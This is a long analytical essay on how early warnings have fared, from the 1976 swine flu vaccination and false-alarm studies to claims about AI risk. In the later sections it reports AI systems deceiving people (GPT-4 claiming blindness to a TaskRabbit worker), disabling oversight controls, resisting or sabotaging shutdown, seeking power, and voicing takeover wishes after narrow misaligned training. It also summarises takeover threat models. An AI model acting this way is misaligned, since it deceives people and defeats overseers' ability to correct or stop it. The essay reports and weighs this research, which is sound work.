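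On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced that the government would offer the vaccine to every American. The decision was urgent partly because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next winter's supply. They usually slaughtered their roosters at that point, and if they did, they could not make more vaccine for several months.

The roosters were a good reason to make the vaccine immediately, but not to inject it right away. One of the CDC's advisers suggested storing it until the virus reappeared. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the worst outbreaks. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination 30 years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, as the best use of the available science in an unprecedented situation.

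However, officials knew more by the time vaccination started on 1 October. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and had published the result in *The Lancet*. American scientists had watched for outbreaks during the southern hemisphere's winter, but Krause (2006) recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that they received only scattered reports of swine flu, in farmers in the American Midwest.

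The programme vaccinated about 45 million people, a fifth of the population, in ten weeks. Officials stopped it on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill. A national count, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979), found 532 patients who had fallen ill after a recent vaccination. Some would have developed the syndrome anyway, but the researchers estimated that the vaccine caused just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* puts the extra risk from later flu vaccines at one or two cases per million doses in the seasons when there was any.

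The virus did not come back. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) that the programme cost the federal government over $100 million and the states about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid another $83 million in compensation.

That does not prove that the decision was wrong. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of that financial loss, spending $137 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 7%. That threshold would be lower for a pandemic like the one in 1918. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still thought the government had been wise to put public protection first. They were defending their own work, since Sencer had been the CDC's director until the new health secretary dismissed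 him.

The same secretary asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard to find out what had happened. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they described specialists who were overconfident in "theories spun from meagre evidence" and a government that committed itself to "deciding more than had to be decided". The government had no plan for reconsidering when new evidence arrived. This criticism is more useful than saying that officials acted too early, because Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited until September to decide about injections.

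Krause headed the government's institute for infectious diseases at the time and supported the programme. He writes that he may have acted too soon on swine flu and, from 1981, too slowly on AIDS.

### What held governments up

| Danger | Early warning | In a journal by then? | Main action | Cost of acting early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1950 | Yes | 1966–1971 (US) | Many early deaths |
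| Carbon dioxide | 1896, much stronger by 1979 | Yes | 1992 treaty, without binding limits | Over half of all fossil-fuel emissions came after 1990 |
| BSE | 1986 | Not until 1987 | 1988–1989, badly enforced | 178 deaths and more than £3 billion |
| CFCs | 1974 | Yes | 1978 and 1987 | New propellants and refrigerants |
| Swine flu | 1976 | No | 1976 | About 400 cases of nerve disorder and over $200 million |

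The slowest responses, to smoking and carbon dioxide, followed warnings in respected journals, so a lack of peer review did not cause those delays. A government willing to act on unreviewed work would not necessarily have moved faster, because it still would have had to raise the price of something millions of people bought every day, against the wishes of large industries. Governments moved faster on CFCs, which only a few companies made and for which substitutes were available.

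Demanding consensus did cause some delay. Doll and Hill's paper on smoking and lung cancer came out in 1950, but an American official who wanted a joint verdict from experts had to wait for the Surgeon General's report in 1964. On climate, such an official would have waited until 1979 or 1990, depending on which report they found convincing.

Swine flu is the one case in the table that supports a peer-review-only rule, because the fastest response followed an unreviewed warning that was wrong. But journals also publish false alarms. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a study of 12 children by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, who suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link. Vaccination rates in Britain fell for years, and measles later returned. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract the study, compared with 13 days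 for the Surgisphere paper.

### Four false alarms out of 88

We cannot tell from a handful of famous cases like these how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. For the first volume, the European Environment Agency had asked companies for examples of needless precautions but received none it considered suitable.

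Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites for alleged false alarms about health and the environment, and interviewed experts from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They ended up with 88 cases. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and scientists had since become at least 67% confident that it was not real. They relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national ones, then on journals.

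| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science was still unsettled | 32 |
| No government had regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the possible harms | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Besides swine flu, the genuine false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, US restrictions on irradiating food to kill germs, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions.

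They also suggest that governments can quickly correct mistakes of this kind, but their own examples offer little support for this. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no more irradiated foods until 1983. Saccharin carried its warning from 1977 until 2000.

### Who chose the cases and who judged them

Hansen and Tickner upheld 4 of the critics' 88 accusations, but that proportion is not the rate of false alarms, which is the share of precautionary measures that proved unnecessary. Estimating that rate would require a list of precautionary measures chosen without regard to how they turned out.

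Critics of regulation supplied most of the accusations. For 28 of the 88, Hansen and Tickner cite a list of "unfounded health scares" by the American Council on Science and Health, a group that campaigns against what it considers baseless scares. For another 15, they cite a book by Steven Milloy, who had run an organisation that the tobacco company Philip Morris helped set up. Critics had also called global warming, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke false alarms. Including weak accusations like these lowers the share that prove correct. The study is therefore good evidence that these critics were often wrong, but much weaker evidence that governments seldom take needless precautions.

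The judges also had a point of view. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the same volume, attributes opposition to precaution to vested interests and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence. Yet Hansen and Tickner wanted strong evidence before they would clear a suspected danger. Proving that something is harmless is difficult, and they point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

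As a result, 32 cases remained unsettled. If all of them proved to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the 88. If none did, the total would stay at 4, or less than 5%. Hansen and Tickner decided whether the danger was real in another 32 cases, and one in eight of those was a false alarm. They also classed BSE as unsettled, in a volume published 17 years after the British government linked it to human deaths, so their verdicts could err in either direction.

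An earlier version of the study had appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*. Cox (2007) replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives*, which welcomed the idea of the study but objected that it had called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and associations in health data as causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently but doubt that this would change the overall picture.

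Their definition also excludes false alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. The 11 unregulated cases include the MMR scare and Bendectin, the morning-sickness drug in the *Daubert* case. No regulator banned Bendectin, but its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of the lawsuits, and American women could not buy an approved equivalent until 2013.

### False alarms that nobody counts

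When a warning is missed, the victims' relatives and lawyers make sure people remember it, but people who lose something to a false alarm may never know. If a government needlessly bans a chemical, manufacturers stop making it and researchers have less reason to study it, so the evidence that it was safe may never appear. Patients who might have benefited from a delayed medicine are also hard to identify.

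Hansen and Tickner also searched only for cases about health and the environment. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famine on that scale did not happen, but fear of overpopulation contributed to harsh policies, including in India, where officials sterilised about 8 million people in one year in the mid-1970s, many under threats or pressure. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after telling the public, on the basis of secret intelligence, that it had weapons of mass destruction. Investigators found no stockpiles. Each of these mistakes did far more harm than the swine flu vaccine.

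Some missed warnings also go uncounted because nobody traced the deaths to their cause. A successful precaution can look like a false alarm afterwards because the harm never happened. But the best-known lists of missed warnings include only dangers that proved real, so they are little help to an official who doesn't yet know whether a new warning is right.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample: 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had collected in the 1970s, before the outcomes of many were known. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so about 42% were false, a much higher rate than 4 in 88. Many of the warnings had led to no regulation, and all had attracted a lot of publicity, so the rate may not apply to other kinds of warning.

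Mazur also found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage made no difference. Officials therefore have some reason to consider who issued a warning, though there are exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, who was working as a writer, not as a research scientist, when she warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*.

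### How far the cases resemble an unprecedented risk

None of the dangers in the table could have killed everyone, so governments that waited too long could still act on what they learned. Doctors learned that smoking was dangerous by counting dead smokers. If the ozone treaty had come ten years later, more people would have developed skin cancer, but governments could still have signed it. Nobody would survive to record that a warning of human extinction had been correct, so the lack of such a record is not evidence that these warnings are always wrong.

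The warning about CFCs is probably the closest match for a speculative warning about AI, because Molina and Rowland used theory to predict worldwide harm before anyone had observed it. But they knew how much of the gases companies were producing, and other chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for advanced AI. Restricting AI would also cost much more than changing the propellant in aerosol cans.

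The flu specialists of 1976 had seen two pandemics in the previous 20 years and knew a good deal about the virus. They had better evidence than people who predict an AI catastrophe, but they were still wrong. That is a reason to be cautious about AI researchers' confident forecasts, including those that nothing will go wrong.

BSE resembles the feared risk from AI in a different way. The disease was new, so Southwood's committee had no past cases to study and relied on a familiar disease that turned out to be a poor guide. BSE also takes years to develop in people. By the time the first victims fell ill, most of those who would later die of it had probably already eaten the infected beef. A government that waits for AI to cause unmistakable harm could have a similar problem if companies and public services have come to depend on the systems responsible by then.

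## How have claims about AI risk fared under academic scrutiny?

Nobody can yet tell whether the warnings about AI and extinction will prove correct, like the early papers on smoking, or mistaken, like the memo on swine flu. But the argument behind them depends on narrower claims, and researchers have proved theorems about some and run experiments on others. Several claims that started as speculation have since appeared in leading journals and at leading conferences, usually in a more limited form.

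### Would most agents seek power?

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom generalised the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in a 2012 journal article. Neither man offered a proof or an experiment, so the thesis was in a journal long before anyone had tested it. Field later found that many AI researchers had barely heard of it.

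*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which NeurIPS published in 2021, proved a version of the thesis. The paper models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. A state that leaves more options open tends to have more power.

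A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent must end up permanently switched off, in room A or in room B. The three states are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order, so there are six ways to assign the points. Being switched off is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, staying on would be best in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds whenever the outcomes of one action include a relabelled copy of the outcomes of another. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

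The theorem covers only agents that act optimally, and Turner and colleagues noted that even superhuman systems rarely do. They added that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else.

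Critics have focused on this last gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorem is about the first claim, but an argument for extinction needs the third.

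Thorstad also objects with a thought experiment in which designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a clever agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The second possibility is more damaging. Training makes some goals far more likely than others, so the share of possible goals that favour power may be very different from the share of trained systems that would seek it. Turner and colleagues had allowed for this in a footnote.

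The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found a tendency to keep options open and to preserve its own desires, but no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. Thorstad adds, citing Gallow, that getting rid of people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute Gallow's finding about preserving desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which *Philosophical Studies* accepted, they argue that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

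Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but nobody can study such agents yet.

Researchers can at least study current systems. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had leading language models run a simulated computer system and looked for attempts to gain resources, avoid shutdown or hide what they were doing. After correcting for scoring errors, they estimated that models sought power in 0% to about 5% of cases, depending on the model. The test detected every case when they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so it probably missed little. Models more often exploited loopholes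 in a task or resisted changes to their goals.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Another part of the argument is that training can give a system a goal nobody intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a preprint by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, argued that training might produce a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own, and that this goal might differ from the one its developers had rewarded. A common comparison is with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care about food and love. Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative".

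Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2022. One demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

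In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Of the experiments, this one is closest to the worry about power, because the agent had learned to pursue something useful only as a means.

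The coin experiment has held up. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated it with the same result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than that it had learned to go for the coin.

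The claim presented at a conference was narrower, however. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about systems that internally search for ways to reach a goal. Langosco and colleagues defined a goal by behaviour. Under their definition, an agent has the wrong goal if it scores badly in a new setting but its behaviour still looks more like pursuing some goal than following a mechanical routine. The experiment did not test whether the agent was searching internally.

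The remedy also required surprisingly little change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agent went after it much more reliably. Shah and colleagues found that if the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. Before these changes, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could not learn from training whether its goal was to reach the coin or the end.

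Thorstad objects that such examples come from very simple systems, and that a language model trained on most of human knowledge is much less likely to make this kind of mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that it understands what people want, but a model can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently as an agent. The easy remedy also depends on developers knowing which situations to include in training. Moving a coin is easy, but creating a realistic chance for a model to take power from people would be much harder.

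### From insecure code to threats

The third claim is that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others. It comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in a preprint in early 2025. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not tell the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as expressing a wish to take over the world or a willingness to kill people. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". Models they trained on secure code did not behave this way.

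How often the models gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. ICML accepted Betley and colleagues' paper in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026.

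Other researchers soon produced the effect in new ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes cases where models were trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. But most of the large replications came out after the *Nature* article, and they found the effect less general than many readers probably assumed.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the biggest of these, with more than a million responses. They asked models to complete neutral sentences, including one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. The researchers reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both very large, showed a consistent effect. Three others showed it in one of two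 training runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they started misbehaving more widely. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping the training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They therefore call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. This seems a little too reassuring, since a developer has to look for the misbehaviour to know when to stop. One of the models they stopped early also did about as badly as the fully trained version on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

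Other studies raise doubts about how stable the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment fell sharply when test questions were formatted differently from those in training. It also casts doubt on the idea that all such models share one internal "misalignment direction" that developers could remove. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice worse.

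The rate of misaligned answers is hard to define. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that it depends on which AI model judges the answers, where the researchers set the threshold and which questions they ask, and that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study of open models in which the rate was well under 1%, though about ten times the rate before the extra training.

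So there is good evidence that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, but the evidence about how often this would happen in practice is poor. An official who read the article in *Nature* in January would have learned about the effect but not about most of its limits, which other researchers reported between May and November, mainly in preprints. Demonstrating the effect is also far from demonstrating a risk of extinction, because a model that writes about taking over the world is not necessarily trying to do it.

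### Machines that improve themselves

The claim that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves has fared worse. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of the claim in a 2010 journal article, and Bostrom did so in a 2014 book. The Global Priorities Institute summarises the idea as each round of improvement making a system better at carrying out the next.

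Thorstad grants that an AI system may be able to improve itself but questions whether the improvements would keep accelerating. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another reason is that very fast growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement at tasks such as chess. A self-improving system might run into similar limits.

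Thorstad's own claim became milder too. He called the growth assumptions behind the idea "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, but "undersupported" in the abstract of the version that *Philosophical Studies* published online in May 2024. Thorstad may have made the change for reasons unrelated to the reviewers, but the new claim is much easier to defend because it requires showing only that the assumptions lack support, not that they are false.

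The article does not settle the matter. AI systems have become much more useful for AI research since Thorstad wrote it, so the first step of the argument looks more plausible than it did. It is still unclear whether progress would then accelerate for long enough to produce AI far more capable than people. Bareis and colleagues found reviewed papers on both sides.

### What chimpanzees can teach AI researchers

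Researchers have also criticised how their colleagues test such claims. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend. All 12 worked at the UK AI Security Institute, so they can't easily be dismissed as people who don't take the risks seriously.

"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares research on AI scheming to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". People were thrilled. But the researchers had become attached to their animals and mostly wrote down the most impressive signing. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, he found that the trainers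 had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated language. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

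Summerfield and colleagues make a similar complaint about the experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight, since a model told to reach a goal "at all costs" may simply be following the instruction. They suggest testing this with a harmless story in which a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. This experiment has the same structure, but nobody would call the model's behavior a threat to humanity.

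Researchers who critiqued the evidence for AI scheming said that, as far as they could see, none of the main studies they reviewed had been through formal peer review. Their own critique was also a preprint. They did not argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they praised some of the research, including the paper on emergent misalignment, which carefully tested when the effect appears.

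Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate objections. One is that a single example is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. They accept that anecdotes can reveal possible dangers, but reply that one bad line call does not show whether a tennis player is a cheat or made a mistake. Another is that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the stakes are so high. They answer that the importance of an outcome should not affect how people assess the evidence for it. That is a good rule for estimating how likely scheming is, but an official deciding how much evidence to require before acting should take the stakes into account.

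The best reply has been to run better experiments. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models ordinary office computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the model had to keep a training run from being lost, and could either ask for an extension or disable the controls that were about to end the run. The researchers ran each of seven tasks in eight versions, changing one thing at a time, such as whether anyone was monitoring the model. They scored what the model did to the files and settings, so they did not have to interpret what it wrote about its reasons.

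In 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), models took the kind of shortcut that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues were looking for. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Telling models that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite a follow-up to an earlier study in which models had often sabotaged their own shutdown. The follow-up suggested that ambiguous instructions explained much of that behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues were therefore right that some striking results would shrink under better controls, but the behaviour did not disappear.

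### Could any evidence count against the argument?

A more sweeping objection is that nobody could test the case for doom. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that no evidence can count against a theory about how AI training works if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. They do not ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on using AI to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

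Barnett and colleagues compare the theory to suspicion of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, and most conceivable motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite real cases, such as a chatbot that praised Hitler and a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things too.

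Commenters on the essay made two main replies. One was that arguments about AI risk are often logical rather than empirical, because some dangerous behaviour would appear only in systems more capable than today's. If a person can think of a way to deceive a system's trainers, a future system might think of it too. The other was that an AI system need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on their book's website, writing that the issue is "not malice, but indifference".

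The first reply only partly succeeds. A valid argument can still have false premises, and researchers can test a premise about what training does to a system. But Barnett and colleagues also weaken their own charge by writing that the theory would most naturally predict that people would often catch today's systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably deny that it predicts this.

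Parts of the argument have proved testable. Barnett and colleagues maintain that, on the whole, "you do get what you train for". Two counterexamples are the agent that ran past the coin, which was easily corrected, and the model that began threatening people after learning to write insecure code. If most such experiments had failed, the case for worrying about AI would be weaker.

### The step to extinction

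In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true. A shorter version later appeared in an academic book.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents is possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
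| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This leads to the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The experiments with coins and insecure code are relevant to the third step because they show that training can produce behavior developers did not intend. The theorem about power is relevant to the fourth. None of this work shows how far a misaligned system would go or whether people could stop it.

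Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the view that an AI system under pressure to seek power may still stop well short of destroying humanity. They point out that most countries want power but do not necessarily obliterate their rivals, partly because they may care at least a little about the people who live there. Someone more worried could answer that rivals of similar strength also restrain countries, and that a far more capable AI system might have no such rivals. Both are arguments by analogy, and no experiment on current systems can decide between them.

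An official who accepted Carlsmith's other numbers but put the chance of full disempowerment at 4% instead of 40% would get a total of about 0.5%. The reviewed research does not rule out either figure, so the official would have to judge the arguments to choose between them.

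## How can speculative work be checked outside journals?

Officials can ask specialists to help judge an argument that no experiment can settle. Specialists can check speculative claims without a journal, and in AI they often do. How reliable their verdict is depends on who they are, what they could see, how long they had and what they were likely to miss.

### Reviews that anyone can read

When Carlsmith wrote his six-step argument in 2021, his employer, Open Philanthropy, asked outsiders to review the draft. Carlsmith lists 12 reviewers whose comments are public, many with his replies. They include Nate Soares, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and David Thorstad, who thinks this is very unlikely. An academic economist also reviewed the draft but declined to make the comments public in this form. The reviewers' own estimates of the total risk ranged from far below 1% to well over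 50%.

Open Philanthropy published these comments, so an official can see which step each reviewer doubts, whereas a journal would have used them to decide whether to accept or reject the paper. Some reviewers objected to the structure of the argument. Splitting a risk into steps that must all happen tends to produce a low estimate, because people rarely give any step a probability near 100%. Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance ends up with an overall estimate of about 26%. When the forecasting company Good Judgment later collected reviews from 21 superforecasters, it added a question about this "multiple stage fallacy".

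The last of these reviews appeared in October 2023. The short academic version came out in a book in 2025, so an official who insisted on it would have waited four years. The main weakness of the process was that Open Philanthropy both employed Carlsmith and chose most of his reviewers, and no independent editor could have stopped the report. The reviewers also had no data to check. Like the project that brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together, the reviews did more to locate disagreements than to resolve them.

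The Unjournal, a non-profit, routinely pays specialists to evaluate research that is already online, mostly in economics and other social sciences, and publishes their evaluations and ratings. In April, according to The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026), its staff were considering a faster, lighter track for AI governance. They were also deciding whether to evaluate a post that Toby Ord had published the previous October, about how efficiently a common way of training AI uses computing power, or whether it was too late to be worthwhile. A claim about current AI may be out of date after six months, even though that is quick for a journal.

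### A physicist reads the code

Volunteer critics sometimes check speculative work. The scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with several appendices and the code for its forecasts. Its authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. Two months later titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which pointed out serious problems that these readers had apparently missed. titotal did the work in spare time and examined only one appendix, which forecasts when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman coder". Such an AI could do any programming task that a leading company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

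The forecast starts from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In one version of the model, this length takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. However many doublings there are, their total time never exceeds 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the model predicts that AI will complete infinitely long tasks in less than four years.

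The starting point makes no difference to that date. As titotal pointed out, the curve would still predict superhuman coders before the end of 2029 even if today's AI could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond. The forecasters had allowed for uncertainty in many of their numbers but not in the 10%, one of the most important.

titotal also found that a curve the forecasters had fitted to test results never entered the simulation, which used dates they had chosen by judgement. A graph they had shared widely did not come from the model either. Journal reviewers might have missed the first of these problems, because finding it required reading the code.

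In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters acknowledge several mistakes. They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing one bug titotal found delayed the median date for superhuman coders by about nine months. After all the corrections, including a few of the forecasters' own, the median from the simpler of their two methods moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

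The forecasters reject most of the other criticisms. titotal thinks nobody should base important decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it, and showed that two curves fit METR's 11 data points almost equally well, though one predicts that AI will be able to complete infinitely long tasks by 2030 and the other predicts tasks of a few months. The forecasters agree that many curves fit the data. But they argue that people already make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They may be right about that, but a model whose answer moves by more than two years after two outsiders examine it can't support a policy that depends on the year. It supports somewhat better the weaker claim that such systems could arrive soon.

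Critics also make mistakes. titotal overlooked a table and had to withdraw an accusation of falsehood. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the critique in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, but thought that in several places it demanded too close a match with past data.

The corrections probably reached very few of the people who had heard the forecast. titotal quotes the forecasters as saying almost a million people visited their website in the first few weeks. 80,000 Hours counted 8.9 million views of its video about the scenario, although viewers watched only 29% of it on average. The critique is almost as long as the appendix it criticises and contains a lot of algebra. If reviewers had found the same errors before publication, the first readers would have seen a better forecast.

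Open criticism also depends on someone being motivated enough to do the work. titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and criticized it only because it kept spreading. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he was disappointed by how little good work had built on it despite the attention. A less famous report may get no careful critic, so an official should not assume that a report is sound just because nobody has found a mistake in it.

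### Checking what a company keeps private

Volunteers can check only what is public. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, and some now let outsiders see part of it. For example, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models. METR (2026) reviewed its report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 after reading a version without the public redactions. Journal reviewers seldom get this kind of access, as the Surgisphere case showed.

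In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Another review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR published the review in May, about three months after the report's date.

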